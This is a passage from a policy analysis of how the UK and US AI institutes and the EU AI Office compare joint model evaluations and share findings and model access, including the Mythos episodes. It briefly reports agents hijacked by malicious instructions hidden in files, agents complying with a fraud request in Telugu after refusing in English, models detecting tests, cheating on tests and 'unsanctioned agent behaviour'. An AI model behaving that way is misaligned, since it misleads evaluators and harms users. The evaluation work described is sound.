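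In practice, the institutes' mistakes are partly related even when they work separately, because they read the same research, some use the same software, and they often depend on the developer for access. If half of each institute's mistakes have a cause that affects all three, the chance that all three miss the capability is just over 10%, however different the rest of their tests are. Having three national institutes therefore gives less protection than it seems to. The institutes also need different questions and different ways of getting the best performance out of a model.

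Running several tests produces more false alarms than running one. If each of three independent tests wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If the results conflicted, ministers and developers could choose the one that suited them.

A common reporting format would keep most of the benefit. Each institute would choose its own test but record how it ran and scored the test. A reader who sees two reassuring results needs this information to tell whether they are independent evidence or the same mistake made twice. The institutes could also add a small set of shared questions to their own tests. If their scores differed on the shared questions, they would look for a difference in how they ran the model. If the scores differed only on their own questions, the tests would be the more likely cause.

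The US government has planned something similar at home. In its Action Plan, it recommended guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate their own use of AI and asked a NIST consortium to develop new metrics, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Under that approach, the agencies would do their own evaluations but share some measures.

### What each government has opposed

Opposing binding international rules is different from opposing technical cooperation, and the public statements of the three governments are mostly about the rules.

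| Government | Binding international rules | Technical cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US | Rejects global governance of AI | Supports work with "like-minded nations"; expects to exchange testing practices with China |
| UK | Protects its regulatory autonomy; has not backed a binding international regime | Has agreements with the US, Canada, Australia, Germany and Singapore |
| EU | Defends its own law; von der Leyen signed the appeal to explore an international institution | Has an arrangement with Singapore and opened a dialogue with the US |

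American support for technical work includes specific initiatives. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced joint projects between the two countries' research and standards institutions, including on AI. The White House release in which Kratsios rejected global governance also announced that NIST would help develop "interoperable and secure standards" for AI agents, so the administration evidently considers the two positions compatible.

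The White House does support some international rules. In the Action Plan, it wanted allies to adopt American export controls and was prepared to use tariffs against those that did not. It also wanted to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises, and to work with allies to spread such measures internationally. It listed standards, along with chips and models, among the American products it hoped to export.

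The administration seems to object mainly to rules that other governments write for American companies. That leaves room for shared test methods, especially if CAISI helps to write them. The AI Office would still have to show that a common method was a joint product, because it would be hard to defend an American test in Brussels or a European one in Washington.

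## Do joint tests produce comparable results?

A shared test method is useful only if two institutes that follow it get similar results for the same model. Most of the evidence comes from five joint exercises between late 2024 and July 2025. In one, three institutes gave a model the same school maths problems and got scores more than five percentage points apart. They found the cause only after sharing their code and reading the model's answers together.

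### Why two careful institutes disagree

Suppose UK AISI and the AI Office use the same task to test whether a model can break into a practice server. Each still has to decide how to word the instructions. One might state only the goal, while the other shows the model worked examples or asks it to reason step by step. Each also has to choose the model's tools, such as a command line or a program for taking software apart.

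Each institute then sets a limit on how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, a model can use in a run. The run stops when the model reaches that limit. A model that needs two million tokens to get into the server will fail if the limit is one million. The number of attempts can also change the score.

Grading is easy when a task has one exact answer, such as a password hidden on a server. For more open tasks, evaluators may use people or a second model as the judge, and human and model judges often disagree. Changing the language of a test can affect both how the model behaves and how the judge grades it.

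The institutes may be testing different versions of a model. The developer may have updated it between the two tests, or a company that hosts it may be running a compressed copy that performs worse. One institute may also have a copy with its safeguards switched off. That institute's score would measure the model's capabilities, while the other's would also reflect its refusals.

Even if the institutes matched all of this, their results would still differ by chance, because models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

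### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI jointly tested two unreleased models in late 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced both, but the institutes' reports show what they meant by a joint test.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) began joint testing with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together to improve the methods and interpret the findings. In biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. UK AISI did not publish its biology results, so outsiders can't compare them with US AISI's.

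In December, US AISI and UK AISI published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, but without tests of safeguards. They used different hacking tasks but the same measure, Pass@10, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| | US AISI | UK AISI, "technical non-expert" tasks | UK AISI, "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of tasks | Cybench, 40 public challenges | Part of a set of 47, of which 15 were public | Part of the same set |
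| o1 | 45% | 79% | 46% |
| Best comparison model | 35% | 90% | 46% |

The US results suggest that o1 was better at hacking than the other models in the comparison, while the UK results suggest that it was no better than the best of them, and perhaps worse. Both could be right, since the tasks were different. The disagreement may also be partly due to chance. The 10-point lead on Cybench amounts to four tasks, and by the institutes' formula each of those two scores has a standard error of about 8 points. The lead also fell to 5 points (35% against 30%) when US AISI used the average success rate per attempt.

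If US AISI had also run the 15 public tasks in the UK set, the institutes could have seen whether their results still differed on the same tasks, which would have helped to explain the difference.

The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so both institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. They cautioned that their error bars did not show how much the results might change with a different set-up. In an exercise at about the same time, the International Network found that changing the set-up can shift results by far more than the error bars.

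### One model, three institutes

US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, just before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on two public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the text doesn't answer every question. The institutes knew both were probably too easy, but they wanted to study the testing process more than the model.

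| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompts for SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

For GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. After reviewing the code and transcripts together, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American one, so most of the gap did not reflect the model's ability at maths.

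For SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team spent more time refining its instructions, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 9.4 points higher than the UK team's. The error margins were under half a point, so chance can't explain the gap, and asking more questions would not have closed it. Both scores are valid measures of the model's performance, the UK's with basic instructions and the US's with careful prompting. An institute worried about misuse would usually want the higher figure, because a determined attacker will refine prompts too.

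US AISI also tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it did best in English. But US AISI gave the model examples of reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. Network members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Languages and judges

The next exercise therefore examined how well models followed safety rules in conversation when the language changed. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which the Network presented in Paris that February. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants, but not the US.

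The same nine participants ran a third exercise, on agents, and published a summary in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, it was the Network's largest so far. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. One part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks contained an openly harmful request, while others had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read.

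Singapore ran the main tests for every language, which removed many of the differences between institutes. The larger model, Model A, behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller Model B did so in 14% to 35%. The best result in the earlier exercise on conversations was about 99%, although the models and tasks were different.

These pass rates come from human graders. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour too, and they disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average. In tests of information leaks, the less reliable judge model disagreed with the humans on 34% of the English tasks and 65% of the Mandarin ones. The judge models were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans marked it as a failure but some judge models passed it. If UK AISI used human graders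 and the AI Office used a judge model, they could report quite different levels of safety from identical transcripts.

Human graders are not always consistent either. Some chose pass or fail for unclear cases that others marked "not applicable". The Canadian and French teams gave Model A different pass rates in English, 57.1% and 60%, perhaps because they treated unclear cases differently.

When tests are translated, an agent's lack of skill can also look like safety. Canadian testers found the agents harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. They suspected that the agents were worse at following the Farsi instructions, and expected safety in Farsi to get worse as the models improved. The safety problem was more obvious in Telugu. Both agents refused in English to pose as a Kenyan phone company and ask a customer to change a PIN through a fake link, but did so in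 Telugu.

### Changing one setting at a time

The AI Office took a bigger part in the hacking tests, which it ran with two other members, UK AISI and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open-weight models, called Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on the 79 tasks of Intercode, an easier benchmark.

The three institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then changed different settings, with the following results.

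| What changed | Effect on success |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | The largest effect: in one comparison, Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F was less sensitive |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Wording of the prompt | No significant effect |
| Removing the Python or command-line tool | No significant effect overall; the models found workarounds but used far more tokens |
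| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |

(In their list of key findings, Seah and colleagues write that temperature affected Model F and not Model E, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. Their detailed analysis has it the other way round.)

Several settings made little difference, which is encouraging, but the finding may not hold for stronger models. Models E and F failed about nine in ten Cybench attempts, and extra tokens don't help a model that can't find a workable approach. A more capable model might use them to complete the task.

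Faults in the test also affected the scores. In one Intercode task, the agent was instructed to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts at the task failed as a result. A search of the transcripts found signs of similar faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. An institute that corrected the file name would report a higher Intercode score than one that did not.

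Seah and colleagues compare models and settings rather than institutes, so their main results don't show how much UK AISI's and the AI Office's results would differ if both ran the baseline. CAISI did not take part, although the institutes used its version of Cybench. The US was still in the Network, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those who attended the directors' meeting that July.

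### The guidance from Seoul

In December 2025, the Network's members gave it a new name, abbreviated to NAAIMES, and made the UK its coordinator. Since then, it has put more of its effort into recording what members learned from the exercises. It completed NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) in Seoul in July.

Its most useful advice on comparability is to treat prompting and scoring separately. Evaluators should always score the models they compare by the same rules, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose. To measure what each model can do at its best, they may need to prompt each one differently. For SQuAD 2.0, this would have meant deciding beforehand whether to measure ordinary or best performance.

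The Network also recommends that evaluators:

- tune their prompts on one set of questions and keep another set for the final score
- record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the settings and whether safeguards were on
- keep complete logs as well as average scores
- check a sample of a judge model's decisions against human ones
- look for signs that the model cheated or realised it was being tested.

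An institute that followed this advice would give a foreign partner most of what it needed to work out why their scores differed. But the guidance doesn't explain how to write new tests or interpret results, and it leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person. Its lack of detailed advice on agents matters particularly because the hacking tests in the 2025 exercise used them. NAAIMES also considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

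The Network published the document in its own name and lists the EU and the US among its ten members, so the AI Office and CAISI support it as part of the group. Both have also been involved in the wider work. The guidance builds on a NIST document about automated benchmarks, and NIST said in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The AI Office's safety unit wrote for a related series of blog posts, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*.

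UK AISI and CAISI have also co-written a paper, cited by NAAIMES, on analysing test logs. The paper is a more specific sign of UK–US cooperation on methods than either government's support for a ten-member document.

### What Inspect does and does not standardise

The Network recommends using established testing software such as Inspect or Moonshot, which Singapore used. These programs send questions to a model, handle errors, keep logs in a consistent format and include many public benchmarks. Using them saves each institute from writing its own code, which could introduce errors, and makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test.

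But the people using Inspect still choose the prompts, token limit, temperature, judge and safeguard settings. When US AISI tested o1 on Cybench in 2024, it adapted the benchmark to run with Inspect and fixed faults in some tasks. It stopped each attempt after 100 messages and used a temperature of 1. The 2025 exercise also used Inspect and an American version of Cybench, but with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a baseline temperature of 0.7. The scores for o1 and Model E therefore come from different tests, even though both used Inspect and a benchmark called Cybench.

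### Three successes against six

Suppose UK AISI and CAISI each run the same hacking task ten times with identical settings. UK AISI records three successes and CAISI records six. Ten runs are too few to tell whether even a gap this large reflects a real difference or chance.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that would fit a small number of results. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of runs, the 95% interval is

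(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For UK AISI this gives about 11% to 60%, and for CAISI about 31% to 83%. A true rate of 45% would fit both results.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. If you wrote the nine successes and eleven failures on cards, shuffled them and dealt two piles of ten, the piles would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference real only when that figure is below 5%.

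The institutes need more runs to detect a smaller difference. The table is based on the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True success rates | Runs needed at each institute |
| --- | --- |
| 30% and 60% | About 42 |
| 40% and 50% | About 390 |
| 45% and 50% | About 1,570 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. At a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, the runs in the last row could use up to 3.9 billion tokens per institute for a single task, so the institutes would have to decide which differences are worth the tokens needed to detect them.

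Showing that two institutes' results agree is just as demanding. Finding no significant difference after ten runs each would be weak evidence of agreement. If the true success rate were 45% in both institutes' tests, each would need roughly 420 runs for a good chance of showing that the two rates were within 10 percentage points.

Running Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each gives 400 runs, which is about enough to compare two institutes' results on those tasks. The runs are less informative about a model's hacking ability in general, because 40 different tasks might have produced a different score. To measure general ability better, the institutes would need new tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones.

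Agreeing on the number of runs and how large a difference matters is therefore more useful than agreeing on which benchmark to use. If UK AISI and CAISI agreed only to use Cybench, they could still be unable to tell whether the difference between scores of 30% and 60% was meaningful. With an agreed rule, they would know in advance which differences to investigate, and they could keep the rule when they replaced the benchmark. NAAIMES recommends calculating the number of test items this way where possible, but it doesn't set a minimum or specify how large a difference matters.

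Running a test more times won't correct a difference in method, though. The US and UK scores on SQuAD 2.0 were both precise but 9.4 points apart. Statistics can show that such a gap isn't due to chance, but the institutes need each other's prompts, code and logs to explain it.

### From public models to frontier models

The GSM8K correction is the strongest evidence that institutes can reconcile their results. It involved an open-weight model and public questions, so the three teams could share everything. Most of the later exercises also used open-weight models and public benchmarks, which made sharing work easier but left the hardest cases untested. Seah and colleagues also withheld the names of their models, so an outside laboratory can't repeat the tests.

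Newer models may be harder to compare because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In the 2025 exercise, graders noticed this in the English tests at least twice for Model A and five times for Model B. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test could look safer to the institute with the less realistic simulation, even if both institutes used the same questions and scoring rules.

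The five exercises also don't directly compare CAISI with the AI Office. CAISI ran tests in the two studies of unreleased models and in the first Network exercise, while the AI Office ran tests in the third Network exercise. UK AISI has worked with both, but its results can't substitute for a comparison between the other two.

CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office could run a three-way comparison on a current model without waiting for a developer's permission. CAISI and UK AISI have each tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the AI Office could download it too. The three could run the same 40 tasks ten times each and exchange their logs. With an unreleased American model, they would first have to settle who may see it and what they may tell each other about it.

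## Can evidence and model access cross borders?

Suppose UK AISI is testing an unreleased model from an American developer and finds that, in four attempts out of ten, the model can break into the software that controls a common type of water pump. Utilities in Ohio and the Netherlands use the same pumps, so CAISI and the AI Office would both want to know before the developer releases the model. UK AISI would face several barriers to sharing the finding, and most of them make it harder to share with the AI Office than with CAISI.

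### One finding, two destinations

The first barrier is the developer's contract. UK AISI has the model only because the developer agreed to provide it, and that agreement may require the institute to keep the results confidential. The UK–US memorandum doesn't override such a term, so the institute would have to ask the developer before sharing them. The developer might readily let the institute share the results with CAISI, which may be testing the same model anyway, but it has less reason to let them go to a regulator.

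Even if the contract allowed sharing, UK AISI might hesitate. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that developers who think an institute shares too much may stop giving it information that it can't compel them to provide. UK AISI would have to weigh the benefit of passing on one warning against the risk of losing access to the developer's next model.

Sharing the details is more likely to expose trade secrets than sharing the warning. A sentence about water pumps reveals little about how the model works, but the full transcripts might contain the developer's private instructions or the model's hidden reasoning. If CAISI had made the finding, American officials would also risk prosecution, because US law makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authorisation, which a non-binding memorandum can't provide.

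Even the warning could be blocked if it relied on classified information. If an intelligence agency had told UK AISI about an unpublished flaw in the pump software, that agency would normally decide who else could learn of it. The UK and the US could share such information through Five Eyes channels. The EU has had agreements on protecting classified information with the US since 2007 and with the UK since 2020, and both cover the Commission. These agreements set rules for labelling and storing classified information but don't oblige anyone to share it. To receive any, the AI Office would need security-cleared staff and approved computer systems.

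The partner then has to keep the material safe. If each body holding the transcripts independently had, say, a 2% chance of leaking them each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three holders and 18% with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In May 2026, journalists asked how the Commission would protect a frontier model if it got access to one, and its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

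The last barrier is that the recipient may have to act on the finding. CAISI could only pass it to other agencies or urge the developer to fix the problem, but the AI Office could open a case. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" request documents, run evaluations and impose fines, so the finding alone would not oblige the Office to use those powers. But if the model later helped someone attack a Dutch waterworks, officials would have to explain why they had done nothing about a risk they knew of. A developer would expect them to act, and could refuse consent for that reason alone.

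A promise not to use the finding as evidence would only partly reassure the developer. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national competition authorities could not use as evidence information that companies had given the Commission for another purpose. But the court added that the authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could take the information into account when deciding whether to open their own investigation. The case was about competition law, and a court might treat the AI Act differently. Still, the AI Office could presumably read a British result and, without using it as evidence, demand the developer's own documents on the same risk.

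### Would a memorandum satisfy Article 78?

Article 78 of the AI Act governs how the AI Office handles confidential information. It also applies to the rest of the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, and it protects trade secrets, source code and national security interests, among other things. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it against cyber-attacks and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

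These rules should make it easier to send information to the AI Office. Sending confidential information the other way is harder because Article 78(5) sets several conditions for exchanges with authorities outside the EU.

| Condition | Could an exchange with UK AISI or CAISI meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The exchange is necessary | Yes, if the Office can justify it case by case |
| It complies with relevant international and trade agreements | Probably |
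| The recipient is a "regulatory authority" | Doubtful, because neither institute regulates AI |
| The two sides have a confidentiality arrangement | Not through a general promise to cooperate |
| The arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality | Only with detailed rules and domestic law behind them |

An ordinary MOU would therefore probably not be enough. The published summary of the UK–US memorandum, for example, doesn't set out how a recipient must protect what it receives. If the Commission signed a similar memorandum with UK AISI, they could discuss public test methods but would have no clear basis for exchanging a developer's confidential results.

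A more detailed MOU might be enough, since the Act requires an "arrangement", not a treaty. Medicines regulation provides a precedent. In 2017 the Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to send EU regulators full inspection reports, including trade secrets. However, Congress had first changed the law, in 2012, to let the FDA share trade secrets with foreign governments that could protect them. Competition policy is a less encouraging precedent. Under a 1991 agreement, EU and US competition authorities generally need a company's consent to exchange its confidential information. When the EU wanted to go further with Switzerland in 2013, it used a binding treaty.

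The MOU would have to specify who may read the information, how to store it, when to delete it, and how to respond if a journalist requests it. It would also have to bar the recipient from passing it on without permission. Since the MOU would not be binding, the guarantee of confidentiality would have to come mainly from domestic law. In the UK, officials already commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure of information that another state or an international organisation gave the country in confidence.

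The words "regulatory authority" may be a harder obstacle. Commission lawyers could read them broadly enough to include a public institute that tests models for a government. If they didn't, the Office would have to share with a British or American regulator, which would probably know less about frontier models than the institute.

Article 78 also preserves the Commission's existing rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Office could therefore probably warn the UK government that a model posed an urgent danger to water utilities without handing over the developer's file. It would be better to agree on the wording of such a warning in advance.

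### How the institutes get their access

An institute that can't see a partner's results may try to run its own tests on the model, but it needs its own agreement with the developer to do so. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research.

NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, but doesn't mention foreign partners in its announcement. It is also unclear whether the August 2024 plan for Britain to take part in giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI still applies now that CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with both companies.

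UK AISI's agreements with developers, who Reuters says include OpenAI and Anthropic, are also voluntary. The memoranda the British government signed with those two companies in 2025 are not binding either.

The agreements between developers and institutes are mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which would allow an institute to share results abroad. Each institute also has to get access to models separately. Even if CAISI has a model, UK AISI still has to persuade the developer to provide it, and so does the AI Office unless it can use its legal powers.

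### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 40 organisations got access, and UK AISI was the only one outside the US, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

The institute published its test results within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later, the British government sent business leaders an open letter with advice on the risks. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) thought few governments had ever reacted so quickly to a frontier model, and wanted to combine British expertise with the EU's power to enforce rules.

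By May, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting model access, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether it had formally asked for any. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder reported that the Commission hadn't yet decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, or the Commission department responsible for digital policy would use it.

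Europeans could judge OpenAI's offer partly because UK AISI had published its results. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* cited the institute's finding that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. The magazine concluded that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as with Mythos. The scores don't quite support that. The 2.8-point gap may be due to chance, and an attack test doesn't measure how well a model helps a bank find flaws in its own systems. But the findings reached the EU without any agreement between the institutes.

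Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after a meeting in San Francisco. Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* described the purpose as fixing security holes, which is different from checking whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act. The two sides still had to settle the terms. Info.sk reported that one sensitive question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

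On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic's employees, and calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

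Anthropic understood that the US government was worried about a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. It disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality.

As described, the order covered all foreign users, including UK AISI's British staff. The institute doesn't appear to have said whether it was exempt or lost access for those weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute later published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, so it did test that model at some point. The order did not name Mythos Preview, which the institute had tested in April.

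The EU had no access to lose, but the order complicated its negotiations. Five days later, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and Anthropic's chief executive that Europeans and Americans shared an interest in being able to use the best models safely. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reported that ENISA officials were due to join another meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

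The Commerce Department first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reported that the department reserved the right to require licences again.

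Foreign institutions did not automatically regain access to Mythos after the order. On 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer, the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to arguments over the type and scope of access as well as to the American restrictions. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026).

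ENISA, an EU agency, gained access to Mythos 5, but the Commission's announcement did not say that the AI Office had. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and can't enforce the AI Act against a developer. Mythos 5 was no longer the latest version, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September. Neither ENISA nor UK AISI received Mythos 5.1.

The AI Office had gained its power to compel access a month earlier, but that might not have helped. The Act applies to models that providers place on the EU market, and a model offered only to American organisations is arguably outside it. A developer might therefore prevent European evaluators from examining its most dangerous model by keeping it in the US. The Office has a better argument for examining Mythos 5, because the same underlying model is in Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public.

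The decision on Mythos 5.1 worried British officials because UK AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

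An American official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Both accounts could be right if American agencies had finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI tested it.

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports, citing the Telegraph, that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

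The often-quoted figure of 17 days without access, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri use, matches the time between the first press reports of the request and of its withdrawal. The actual interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the press first reported the request. It may also have affected fewer models than the headlines suggested. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out.

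### What to share with the wider Network

The Mythos case involved a few governments and one company. Sharing with the whole International Network is riskier because its ten members have different laws, security levels and relations with developers. Thurnherr therefore proposed in 2025 that the UK and US institutes sort their information into three tiers.

She would have the institute first ask whether sharing an item would build trust, help other institutes develop their skills, or bring the members closer to agreement. If so, the institute should check whether the item contains proprietary information and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security. If neither is a concern, it should share the item by default. If the risk is unclear, it should decide case by case, and if the risk is clear, it should withhold the item from the Network for now.

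| Information | Default | Thurnherr's main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lessons on running an institute; research plans | Share | Others learn faster and avoid duplicating work |
| Evaluation standards | Share | Members get better at running tests and interpreting results |
| Risk management standards | Share | Governments can agree on how likely a harm is, even if they set different limits |
| Testing software such as Inspect | Share | New institutes can contribute sooner |
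| Definitions of an AI incident | Share | Common terms would make an international reporting system easier to build |
| Early research results | Case by case | They prevent duplication but may reveal how to make models more capable |
| Risk estimates and forecasts | Case by case | They help governments prepare but could show criminals which models are worth stealing |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Case by case | More institutes could run tests, but so could people trying to bring out dangerous capabilities |
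| Pre-deployment results, after release | Case by case | They help members agree on what models can do but may upset the developer |
| Results for released models | Case by case | The same |
| Pre-deployment results, before release | Withhold | A leak could help commercial rivals or hostile states |
| Access to unreleased models | Withhold | The same |
| Model weights, training data and other proprietary information | Withhold | The same |
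| Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold | They could reveal weaknesses that help thieves steal a model |

The institutes could still share items in the last group with a trusted ally, much as the UK and Canada plan to do with sensitive reporting.

Thurnherr's distinction between evaluation standards and detailed methods complicates the case for aligning methods first, because methods are harder to share than supporters of that approach often assume. Institutes can freely share general rules for testing, but when they got different scores for Llama 3.1, they needed one another's code and transcripts to find out why. For a dangerous capability, the same details could show an attacker how to get the best performance out of a model, so they would go in Thurnherr's middle tier, and sharing them would need a decision each time.

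Her tiers also depend on circumstances that have since changed. She assumed that the UK and the US had more direct access to frontier developers than other members did, but in September 2026 Britain found that the US government could interrupt its access. She also wrote that good relations with developers would matter less if the two institutes gained powers to compel them. Neither institute has gained such powers, but the AI Office, another member of the Network, now has them. She expected to revise the framework often, and these changes would justify a revision.

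### Ways round the barriers

Tiers save time because officials don't have to debate every document, but the most urgent information usually belongs in the most restricted tier. The water-pump finding would be a pre-deployment result, so officials would by default withhold it from the Network while other countries could still prepare. An emergency exception would help if it let officials share a short warning without the full result.

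UK AISI could write a summary that left out the transcripts, the private test questions and anything that would help an attacker. It might report only that the model can attack a certain class of pump and that utilities should install the latest update. The AI Office could act on that within hours. But it couldn't check whether the test was sound or work out why its own result differed, so a summary works better for warning people than for harmonising evaluations.

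Developers could consent in advance through access agreements that let an institute send named partners any finding above an agreed level of severity, with a day's notice to the company. Similarly, companies that need approval for a merger in both Washington and Brussels often sign waivers that let the two competition authorities discuss their documents. They sign because it may speed up a decision they need, but a frontier developer needs no approval from UK AISI or CAISI and may see little benefit in signing. A developer's consent also can't override an objection from its government.

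A secure joint facility would let evaluators from two institutes work on the same model without either taking a copy home. They could examine the transcripts together and leave with only an agreed report. This would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but it would be expensive and visiting staff might need security clearance. Locating the facility in the US would not guarantee access for British evaluators, because the June order applied to foreign nationals inside the country. It would have barred a British evaluator in a Maryland laboratory just like a colleague in London. A facility in Britain would need American permission to make the model available there.

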